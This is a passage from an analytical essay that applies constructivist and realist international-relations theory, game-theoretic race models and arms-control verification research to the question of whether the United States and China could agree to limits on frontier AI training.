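Wendt argues that anarchy is what states make of it, but he gives two reasons why they often cannot make something else of it. A self-help system rewards competition and punishes generosity, so a state that tries to behave differently may not last long enough to set an example. Governments also have commitments to voters and allies that depend on the state's existing identity. He thought the United States during the Cold War, for example, would have given up its role as promoter of human rights more readily than its role as leader of anticommunist crusades.

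Without sovereignty, a state's only claim to its land was its ability to hold it. States first escaped this condition by recognising each other's exclusive authority within agreed borders. This took little trust, because each state could respect the others' borders as long as they respected its own. But recognition also changed what states wanted. Australia, for example, could conquer Vanuatu, and Wendt doubts that sanctions would do Australia much harm, yet it has no interest in doing so.

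A realist can reply that Vanuatu is not worth conquering. Wendt answers that while European states were learning to respect each other's sovereignty, they were conquering and enslaving peoples in Africa and the Americas whom they did not recognise as sovereign. The sociologist David Strang found that recognised states survived better than unrecognised ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because stronger states may have gained recognition more easily.

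Repeated cooperation is a slower route out of self-help. Game theorists had shown that selfish players who expect to keep meeting can learn to cooperate, but usually treated the players' preferences as fixed. Wendt argues that the habit of cooperating gradually changes those preferences. He applied this to Western Europe just after the Cold War. He expected its governments to drift back to balancing against each other if they had cooperated only out of fear of the Soviet Union, but not if forty years of common institutions had changed how they saw themselves.

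The record since then favours Wendt. France and Germany have not armed against each other, and when Britain left the European Union in 2020, neither side began to treat the other as a military threat. Mearsheimer warned in 1990 that Europe would become more violent if the superpowers withdrew. But American troops stayed, so the condition for his prediction was never fully met.

Wendt says that this route is open only to states that do not already see each other as enemies. Those that do will find even small risks of exploitation hard to accept. For them he describes deliberate change, with Mikhail Gorbachev's "New Thinking" as the example:

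1. Agreement on the old identity breaks down. By the 1980s fewer Soviet leaders believed Lenin's theory that capitalist and socialist states must come into conflict. The economy was falling behind, and Western governments had given assurances that they did not intend to invade.
2. Leaders examine how their own conduct has kept the conflict going. Gorbachev recognised that Soviet aggression had given the West reason to fear his country.
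3. They act as if the relationship had already changed, and make concessions large enough that the other side finds it hard to go on treating them as an enemy. Gorbachev withdrew from Afghanistan and eastern Europe and made deeper arms cuts than he asked of the West. Wendt borrows the sociologists' word "altercasting" for this technique of treating others as though they already had the role one wants them to play.
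4. The other side responds in kind, and keeps doing so until both have come to rely on it. Without that response, the state that took the first step pays for it and the experiment ends.

A realist would explain the same events by Soviet decline, since a state that can no longer sustain a contest has reason to end it. Mearsheimer added that a large nuclear arsenal let Gorbachev take risks without fear of invasion. Wendt accepted the point about the arsenal, but replied that another leader might have responded to decline more aggressively. Decline gave Moscow a reason to change its policy but did not determine which policy it chose.

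Russia's later wars against Georgia and Ukraine make it hard to call the new relationship a lasting success. Constructivists can say that the West rewarded Moscow too little, or that Russian domestic politics restored the old identity. Both explanations are plausible, but if constructivists can use either one after the event, their theory did not predict the outcome.

### Enemies, rivals and friends

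In his 1999 book, Wendt replaced the three security systems with three "cultures of anarchy", each based on a role that states assign to one another. He named the cultures after philosophers but did not claim to follow their ideas closely.

| Culture | What a state expects of the others | What their military power means to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hobbesian: enemies** | They deny its right to exist and will use force without limit | A sign of when they will attack |
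| **Lockean: rivals** | They accept its right to exist but may fight over territory or policy | A concern, though rarely a threat to survival |
| **Kantian: friends** | They settle disputes without force and help against outsiders | Help in a common defence |

"Culture" here means only shared expectations, which need not be friendly. Two armies that know how to issue threats, arrange truces and accept surrenders share knowledge that they may use to keep fighting for centuries. In a Hobbesian world, strong states absorb weak ones. Wendt cites an estimate that the number of independent political units fell from 600,000 in 1000 BC to about 200 today. Most small states now survive, which suggests that the rules have changed. Wendt classes the modern state system as Lockean, with relapses under Napoleon and Hitler.

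A state may conform to any of these cultures because it is forced to, because it calculates that conforming serves its interests, or because it believes the norm is legitimate and sees following it as part of its identity. Realists tend to explain norms by force, liberal institutionalists by interest, and constructivists by legitimacy, but Wendt treats these as degrees to which a state has absorbed a norm. Which one applies has to be settled case by case.

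An outsider may be unable to tell for years why a government obeys a rule. Suppose a government keeps its companies below an international limit on AI training. It may fear sanctions, think the limit hurts its rival more, or believe that no responsible state would exceed it. Only a change in circumstances would reveal which. A government that feared sanctions would let its companies exceed the limit if the sanctions ended. A government acting from self-interest would do the same if the limit began to favour its rival. A government that thought the limit legitimate would accept some loss before giving it up, though probably not an unlimited one.

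The same distinction applies to hostility. States can go to war because others force them to, because it serves their interests, or because they have come to see struggle as natural and honourable. Wendt concludes that the more deeply states have absorbed a culture, the harder it is to change, which surprises people who associate constructivism with optimism. If power politics rested only on coercion, it would end when the coercion did. Realists, who give ideas little weight, should therefore think ideas are easy to change.

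### How a norm spreads

Wendt explains how states come to see each other as enemies or friends, but he says less about how a particular standard, such as a ban on a weapon, becomes accepted. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink addressed that problem in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) by dividing the life of a norm into three stages.

A norm emerges when people whom constructivists call norm entrepreneurs set out to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, saw thousands of wounded men lying untended after the battle of Solferino in 1859. He campaigned for the protection of the wounded and helped found what became the Red Cross, and governments adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. Norm entrepreneurs usually need an organisation behind them and a description of the problem that connects it with something people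 already care about. They also have to displace existing norms, such as the ideas commanders already had in Dunant's case about who could enter a battlefield and whose wounded they owed care.

Most campaigns go no further. But if enough governments join, the norm reaches a tipping point and spreads quickly. Finnemore and Sikkink found that this rarely happened before about a third of the world's states had adopted the norm. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. After the tipping point, governments often join without much pressure at home, because they want other states to see them as legitimate. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted. For example, few governments now debate whether women should vote.

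The figure of one third comes from a small number of cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that nobody had a good theory of why tipping occurred where it did. They added that some states are critical, meaning that the norm would fail in its purpose without them. British and French support mattered for the norm against landmines because both countries had produced them, while a country that had never made or used mines could contribute little more than its signature.

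For limits on frontier training, the support of critical states matters far more than the number of states that agree. A third of the 193 members of the United Nations is 65, and 65 governments without a frontier laboratory could endorse a limit while the largest training runs continued. The landmine treaty could save lives without the United States, Russia and China because each country that gave up mines made some fields safer. But a limit meant to keep anyone from building an uncontrollable AI system would fail if one capable state ignored it. Smaller states could help persuade the United States and China to accept such a limit, but could not substitute for them.

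### Uncertainty about the future

Fiammenghi, in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, calls Wendt's thesis "true in a trivial sense". Power politics would of course end if every state were peaceful and refused to take part. But no state can make this decision for the others, and each has to choose a policy before it knows what they will choose.

Copeland (2000), in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism*, makes the more specific objection that Wendt overlooks how uncertainty affects states. A government may know that its rival is peaceful today but not who will govern there in ten years. If it expects to be weaker by then, it may compete now as a precaution. Two peaceful states could therefore start competing as realists predict, even if neither misreads the other. Ironically, Copeland argues, the constructivist point that identities can change gives prudent leaders more reason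 to worry, because domestic upheaval can change a rival's identity without any influence from abroad.

Wendt had partly answered this in 1995, when he wrote that he could not be certain of walking safely to class either, but went anyway because an attack was unlikely. Whether that answer works depends on how much a state could lose. Suppose a state gains 1 from a deal if its partner keeps to it and loses 10 if the partner cheats. The state should accept if it puts the chance of cheating below 1 in 11, about 9%. If it would lose 100, the chance must be below 1 in 101, just under 1%. Few governments could be that sure of what a rival will do a decade ahead. The state could accept a higher chance of cheating if having no deal were itself dangerous, as in Lieshout's objection to Grieco.

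Copeland's objection is therefore stronger for frontier AI training than for most of the relations Wendt wrote about. A broken trade agreement costs money, and the injured side can retaliate the following year. If leads in AI compound, a state whose rival cheated might never be able to retaliate. Constructivists can still explain why Washington expects Beijing, but not London, to cheat, but they cannot dismiss a risk of cheating merely because it is small.

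Wendt replied to his critics in a 2006 volume of their essays. He now thought his 1999 book had been wrong to separate mind from matter, and proposed rebuilding social theory on quantum physics. Few colleagues adopted the proposal, and it is hard to see how a government could use it to judge a rival's intentions.

### Why power politics has lasted

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer asked why realist ideas have prevailed for so many centuries if shared ideas make the international system, and why anyone should expect better ones to replace them. He pointed to Markus Fischer's research on feudal Europe between 800 and 1300, when lords professed the unity of Christendom yet fought, made alliances and seized land much as modern states do. Their professed ideals seem to have had little effect on their conduct.

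Wendt replied that Mearsheimer had confused description with explanation. The dispute is about why states fight, so neither war nor peace settles whether realism is right. Wendt accepted all five of Mearsheimer's premises about anarchy and state motives, but denied that they led to power politics without a further assumption about how states regard each other. He said realists kept making such assumptions when they brought in extreme nationalism or distinguished aggressive states from satisfied ones. He also thought Mearsheimer had exaggerated the amount of conflict. He argued that most states obey most international law most of the time, and that the peace between Norway and Sweden can be explained without a balance of power.

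Fischer's lords are less of a problem for Wendt than they seem, because constructivists do not judge what people believe about each other by what they preach. The lords may have shared an ideal of unity and still firmly expected their neighbours to attack. But if constructivists infer that expectation only from the fighting, they cannot use it to explain the fighting without arguing in a circle. They need independent evidence, such as private letters or records of deliberations, that the expectation existed before the fighting and influenced it.

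Wendt argues that power politics persists because it confirms itself. A government that expects an attack arms itself, its neighbours see the weapons and arm in turn, and the government concludes that it was right. This can happen even if no government is foolish or wicked. Wendt also says that a structure's social origin does not guarantee that anyone can change it, and that a structure may leave its members too little room to experiment.

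This account explains well why power politics lasts once it has begun, but not why it began in so many places that had little contact with each other. Wendt can answer that one predatory state in each region would have been enough to start it. But the more often he relies on predators, the closer he comes to saying that anarchy will produce self-help sooner or later, which a realist would accept.

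*Anarchy and Identity* (Mercer, 1995) offers another answer, from psychology. It draws on social identity theory to argue that relations between states are inherently competitive because of how people think about groups. The theory grew out of experiments in which Henri Tajfel divided Bristol schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds and asked them to share out money. Many gave up some of their own group's earnings to widen its lead over the other group. In Grieco's terms, group membership alone pushed k above zero, before the groups had done anything to each other. Wendt called this a good argument, but thought that growing interdependence and a shared identity could sometimes overcome the tendency. Findings from schoolboys dividing small sums also may not apply to governments, which have foreign ministries and decades of records.

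### What constructivists should expect of AI

The United States and China disagreed about Taiwan, trade and espionage before AI became an issue between them, so a constructivist would expect each to interpret the other's training runs in light of those disputes. The export controls that both governments turned to in 2026 could work like the gestures in Wendt's first meeting, with each side's precautions giving the other a reason to take more. However, the sequence alone does not show that one side's controls caused the other's.

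If Wendt is right, a state's fear of foreign AI should depend more on its relations with the country developing it than on that country's computing capacity. Following one country over time would test this better than comparing Britain with China, which differ in power as well as in friendship with Washington. If a country's relations with Washington soured while its computing capacity stayed the same, and American officials then began to treat its laboratories as a threat, constructivists could explain a change that the distribution of power could not.

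Constructivists should also expect gestures that require sacrifice to achieve more than declarations. A government that opened a large data centre to foreign inspectors before asking for anything in return would be doing something like what Gorbachev did. The first such step might fail, but if several such steps, answered in kind over years, left both governments as suspicious as before, that would count against the theory.

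A breakdown of trust between allies would also count against Wendt's theory. The United States and its European allies have cooperated for so long that, on his account, each should regard the others' security as partly its own. If frontier AI began to promise decisive military power and these governments started to sabotage each other's training runs, capability would have outweighed shared identity, as Mearsheimer would predict. An agreement between enemies would be weaker evidence against Wendt. If Washington and Beijing accepted a limit as soon as inspectors could check it, but remained as hostile as ever, they would have cooperated without the change of identity that he thought so important. Defensive realists would then have been right that the missing condition was verification.

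Wendt named two other findings that would weaken his case. One is that states' identities come mainly from domestic politics. If American hostility to Chinese AI rose and fell with elections in Washington regardless of what Beijing did, interaction between the two would explain little. The other is that identities change too slowly to matter. Western Europe took four decades to remake its relations, and even Gorbachev needed about six years. If AI systems began to design their successors within a few years, the rivalry between Washington and Beijing might outlast the period in which a limit could help. Wendt in effect conceded that an analyst could reasonably treat what each side wants as fixed for that period.

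## Do the payoffs of an AI race rule out restraint?

If what the American and Chinese governments want will change too slowly to matter, as Wendt allowed, the next question is what each should do given what it wants. The usual tool for answering it is game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The answer depends on the payoffs, which anarchy does not set. People who think a limit on frontier training is hopeless often assume that the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If the payoffs were different, two equally selfish governments would be in a stag hunt, in which each prefers to hold back if the other will and to race if the other will not.

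The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while a passing hare tempts each to leave. Waltz retold it in 1959 to show why cooperation fails under anarchy. Jervis pointed out in 1978 that a hunter has no reason to leave if he expects the others to stay and prefers his share of a stag to a hare.

### An illustrative game

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Two states each decide once, simultaneously, whether to race or to restrain their frontier training. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 2. If one or both race, a catastrophe occurs with probability q, in which case each gets −100. If there is no catastrophe, a lone racer gets 10 and its rival gets −10, while two racers each have an expected payoff of 0 because either could win.

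A state that races alone therefore expects a payoff of 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q, compared with 2 if it had held back. The two payoffs are equal when q is 8/110, about 7.3%. If q is lower, racing is better even against a rival that holds back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If q is higher, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, and the game is a stag hunt.

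| Probability of catastrophe (q) | Both restrain | Lone racer | Lone restrainer | Both race | Restraint pays if the rival restrains with a probability of at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 2 | 4.5 | −14.5 | −5 | Never pays |
| **10%** | 2 | −1 | −19 | −10 | 75% |
| **20%** | 2 | −12 | −28 | −20 | 36% |

The last column comes from comparing the average payoffs of restraint and racing. If p is the probability that the rival shows restraint, then at q = 10% restraint is worth 2p − 19(1 − p) and racing is worth −p − 10(1 − p). Restraint is better once p exceeds 0.75. Two governments would therefore both race if each thought the other had a 60% chance of showing restraint, but both would hold back if that chance were 80%, even with the same danger and the same weapons.

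There is no world government in any row of the table, and the balance of power is the same in every row. Only the estimate of danger changes, and in the lower two rows the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. The history of gestures and responses that Wendt describes could produce those expectations. A realist can fairly add that the payoffs of 10 and −10 come from the distribution of power, so material facts still determine when beliefs affect the outcome.

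The two games also require different kinds of agreement. At q = 5%, a state that races alone gains 2.5 more than it would under mutual restraint, so an agreement would need a penalty larger than 2.5, and under anarchy nobody can be relied on to impose one. At q = 10%, no penalty is necessary. Each state needs only enough assurance that the other will show restraint, which depends partly on how well it can detect cheating.

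The severity of the catastrophe matters as much as its likelihood. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the crossover would fall from 7.3% to about 0.8%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, analyzes a similar game in which mutual restraint has a payoff of zero. The crossover in that game is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that an individual leader might see rapid progress as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely, which would make winning worth far more to that leader.

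### More players and different dangers

The example has only two states, and adding more makes restraint harder. Suppose a state at q = 10% faces five rivals, and if any one of them races, the effect is the same as before. Even if each rival is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is about 59%, below the 75% that restraint requires.

The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger once the first has started. This may be wrong, since either of two hurried projects could cause a catastrophe. At q = 20%, a state that restrains while its rival races expects a payoff of −28. If joining the race would raise the probability of catastrophe above 28%, the state should hold back even if its rival races, so restraint would not require either side to trust the other.

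The example also leaves out repeated play, differing estimates of risk, and uncertainty about who is ahead. Each of the published models includes some of these complications, but usually simplifies something else to do so.

### Teams that cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled an AI race when such a race was still largely hypothetical. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. A team gets 1 if it finishes first without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. When e, which they call enmity, equals 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

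If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if this exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero, so in this model the feelings that constructivists emphasise can matter as much as the number of competitors.

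Teams that know each other's progress can face a higher risk. If the two hostile teams know both teams' capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners to stay in front. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) later qualified this result, finding that public knowledge of capabilities reduces risk except where rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

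Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, so fear of disaster can do little to restrain anyone. In the illustrative game, the same assumption would reduce the loss from a catastrophe from 100 to 10 and raise the threshold at which the game becomes a stag hunt to 40%.

### The Manhattan Trap

By 2024, some Americans wanted a national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, before China did. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that the case for such a programme is self-defeating. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake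 of argument.

A national project would then face the two dangers that Hendrycks and colleagues later described: attack by rivals and loss of control. Loss of control would be especially likely because one state could gain such a lead only through very rapid progress, which would leave its engineers little time to learn how to control the system. Even a system that obeyed its operators would threaten American democracy, because the few people in charge of it would be more powerful than Congress, the courts and the rest of the armed forces.

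Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone should get 2 and its rival 0. The paper's table has these two figures swapped, which would make restraint better whatever the rival did. With the figures corrected, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine. This is why they think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

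The argument works best against people who expect a sudden, decisive victory. A government could also race for a series of smaller economic and military advantages, and such a race would give its rivals less reason to start a war. The threat to democracy also would not deter leaders who expected to hold the new power themselves.

They also describe a case in which a realist government would race. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. Suppose it also regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control. Building then leaves a 90% chance of avoiding both outcomes, and holding back leaves only 80%. But the 20% is Washington's estimate of what China will do. If an agreement brought it below 10%, Washington would hold back for the same selfish reasons.

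### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

At RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the choice between the two games into a single inequality. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first country to develop it gets A and the second gets B. If either country rushes, both bear a cost c. A cautious country facing one that rushes comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

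(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and becomes a stag hunt if c is the larger. If coming first is worth 100 more than coming second and x is 0.3, rushing brings an expected advantage of 20, so a shared cost above 20 makes mutual caution stable.

RAND's model also has a version with many rounds, in which the game ends when AGI arrives, so neither side can retaliate against cheating after that. Abraham and colleagues find that caution is easier to sustain if it brings large benefits in the meantime and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. This suggests that governments would find it easier to agree on restraint early than when both believed AGI was a few months away.

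### A selfish case for a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which catastrophe can be much worse than defeat. The paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Two states choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing, which carries none. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe. The better-placed state is more likely to win, though racing improves either state's chances against a rival that pauses. The greater the technological uncertainty, σ, the less a lead or faster development guarantees victory.

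Take two equal states in a contest where the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). Their formulas then give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, so that catastrophe is at most 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the game is a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races, because a cautious state might still finish first and spare everyone the risk.

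Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is unsure whether rushing will win the race has less reason to rush.

The results change when one state is well ahead. Suppose C is 3, W and σ are as before, and the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The trailing state races, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency in a repeated game, although the risk in that experiment fell only on the player who took it.

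The weaker state may need compensation to stop racing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* cites a model in which a leader that is far enough ahead gains by sharing some technology with its rival if the rival leaves the race in return. A government worried about relative gains would be reluctant to make that trade.

A "pause" in this model is also closer to slowing development than to a lasting ban. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe, and collects the winner's prize. This assumes that enough caution can remove the danger altogether. If no delay could make the system safe, the reward for waiting would be smaller than in the model.

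Roussel and colleagues think that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more harmful, so a stable moratorium may be nearer than people assume. They cite polls, open letters, official statements and new public institutes for AI safety. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but an official can sign a statement about extinction and still think winning the race is worth a 15% risk.

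### Can one side stop once the race has begun?

In a real race, a company or government can slow down, watch its rival and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two profit-seeking firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than full speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and this risk never falls as the gap widens.

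When the risk is low, the two firms race. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are stable, much as in a stag hunt. When the risk is high, pacing remains stable but perpetual racing does not. This is more hopeful than the illustrative game, in which mutual racing is stable at every q below 100%. The results differ because a firm that pauses alone can count on its rival to fear disaster too and soon slow down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. But they find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

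Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He describes a race to AGI in which the winner takes almost everything and the rival is already accelerating. A state that waits still suffers any catastrophe its rival causes, and loses its independence if the rival succeeds. The harm from a catastrophe is therefore the same whether the state races or waits, so it doesn't affect the state's choice. Tan calls the conditions in which states go ahead despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

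The same cancellation occurs in the illustrative game if the rival is certain to race. Racing is then worth −100q and restraint −10(1 − q) − 100q. The −100q term appears in both, so racing is better by 10(1 − q), even if the payoff from catastrophe is −1,000,000 instead of −100. Fear of catastrophe can therefore restrain a state only if its restraint might keep its rival from racing.

Tan therefore explains well why a race is hard to stop, but he takes the rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts his model with RAND's, in which states can still choose whether to start. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that fall behind still earn money, so they have something to protect even in second place. The dispute is partly about the technology, because if one state can win the whole prize, the other has little reason to wait. Tan proposes that the winner share the prize. In the illustrative game,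 halving both the winner's gain and the loser's loss would lower the crossover from 7.3% to 2.9%.

### When states disagree about the danger

A realist can accept all the calculations and still expect a race, because nobody has measured q. In RAND's model, both countries have the same view of the risks and rewards, and Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as an objective quantity. Real governments rely on different advisers, and under anarchy no institution can settle the question for them.

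Suppose Washington puts q at 3% and Beijing puts it at 20%. For Washington, racing alone is worth 10 − 3.3 = 6.7, compared with 2 for mutual restraint, so it races whatever it expects Beijing to do. If Beijing understands this, it has to choose between −28 for restraint and −20 for racing, so it races too, even though it believes there is a one in five chance of catastrophe. One confident government is enough to start the race, whatever the worried one promises. The result is the same if Beijing is the confident one.

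A government may also think its own laboratories are safer than its rival's. If it puts the risk of disaster at 2% when it races alone and 20% when its rival does, racing alone is worth 7.8 to it and letting the rival race alone is worth −28. If both governments think this way, each will race and believe it is making the world safer. Neither can easily convince the other that it is wrong, because a government that expected to lose would warn of disaster whether or not it believed the warning.

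Even the confident Washington in this example would prefer mutual restraint, worth 2, to mutual racing, worth −3. It could accept a limit if the penalty for cheating exceeded 4.7, the gain from cheating (6.7 instead of 2). But if it were confident enough in its lead to expect to win four races out of five, mutual racing would be worth 6 without a catastrophe and about 2.8 after allowing for a 3% risk, still more than mutual restraint. It would then refuse a limit even if it were certain that China would comply, so neither anarchy nor mistrust of China would explain the refusal.

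## Could a limit on AI training be verified?

A government that prefers mutual restraint to a race will still want to know whether its rival is complying. Verification, the means of checking compliance with an agreement, gives it the assurance that a stag hunt requires. If verification is impossible, two governments that both want a limit may never get one. The obstacle would then lie in the technology as well as in anarchy, which makes the inability to verify the strongest candidate for a structural cause other than anarchy.

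### What inspectors see besides violations

Arming is expensive, and two states could usually reach the same settlement without it and share the savings. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states arm anyway because inspectors checking for weapons would see too much else. An inspection of a military base shows whether it holds forbidden missiles, but also how to attack it. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove that it is not arming by letting its rival look wherever it likes.

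Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state will keep to a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which the cheating side would lose. G is the gain from success compared with being caught, and k is the programme's cost. Suppose λ is 10%, S is 5, G is 40 and k is 1. Monitoring must then detect at least 56% of programmes that have not yet succeeded, or 78% if G rises to 50.

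The deal must also be safe for the state being inspected. Suppose that inspections that catch more than 70% of violations would reveal so many of that state's weaknesses that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If the prize is 40, inspections that catch between 56% and 70% of violations would satisfy both sides, but if the prize is 50, no level of monitoring would.

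If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in this model, however large the prize. A state with perfect monitoring would learn of cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal. The compounding leads that realists fear in AI would therefore not rule out a limit by themselves. But the model assumes that a state can make only modest progress before its rival can react. This conclusion would not hold if a few weeks of undetected training could decide the contest.

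The history Coe and Vaynman examine fits the model well. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, which Britain resisted. Its ministers feared that inspectors would reveal how short of supplies British forces were, and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

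Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

American and Soviet negotiators found a way around the problem in the 1980s. They wanted a treaty to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, but a factory that made them might also make missiles that remained legal. American engineers devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the design of the legal ones. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

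In all these cases, the danger of inspection depended partly on technology and partly on the monitoring state. Under anarchy, that state could not bind itself to ignore what it learned, and how much this mattered depended on what it wanted. Saddam had more to fear from American inspectors than a friendly government would have had from the same people with the same equipment, so constructivists can fairly claim part of this explanation too.

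### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

Some technologies make the trade-off worse. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions, and by how widely armies and the economy use them. Inspectors need closer access when the two versions look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

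| | Few uses, largely separate from other activities | Many uses across armed forces or the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military versions are easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspectors' access |
| **Military versions are hard to recognise** | Plants that make nuclear fuel: inspections are intrusive but reveal little else | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: the "dead zone" |

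They found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no effective verification and which the Soviet Union secretly violated. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections close enough to settle such doubts could expose sensitive information.

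A technology can also move from one cell to another. In 1964, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, but in 1972 they agreed to limit their missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence had already located the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962, but the same rockets and sites served the space programme. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos, which looked nothing like a space centre. Both changes probably helped. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments could make AI easier to monitor by changing how and where they build data centres, as well as by using better sensors.

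*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a volume from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Its contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI poorly. In their chapter, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone for arms control and reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. Inspecting a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's military or economy, but inspectors of an advanced AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how a government or company was using it. That could expose both military and commercial secrets.

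Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable, for instance through digital watermarks or separate hardware. Members would withhold technology from outsiders that refused to do the same. Companies would join to sell to governments and avoid being shut out of markets. Vaynman and Volpe concede that the arrangement could work only if no member could keep a secret lead for long or gain much from one. If leads in AI compound, neither condition holds. The cartel also would not limit training, since a company could still build a civilian model of any size.

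Their case against verifying AI is weaker for a limit on training. The 2023 study left out technologies that merely improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, partly because states gain little from restricting them. The 2025 chapter describes AI as this kind of technology, so the historical record behind the dead zone does not directly cover AI.

A cap on training would also apply to both military and civilian work, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman say in a footnote that a ban on all mechanised vehicles in the interwar period would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but would have deprived the economy of cars and lorries. A cap on training would be less drastic, since smaller models would remain legal, but it would still forbid some larger models that customers wanted.

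Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI and have few ties to the economy, so states could verify a ban on it. This description fits a secret government project better than the present industry. Companies train frontier models in the same kinds of data centres that serve their customers, and superintelligence might be the next commercial model.

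In his chapter in the RAND volume, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state disarm a nuclear rival, because the attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation it could never rehearse. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a port. If Fearon is right, the prize for cheating, G, is smaller than many people assume. Reducing G from 50 to 30 in the example above would lower the detection rate a deal needs from 78% to 33%.

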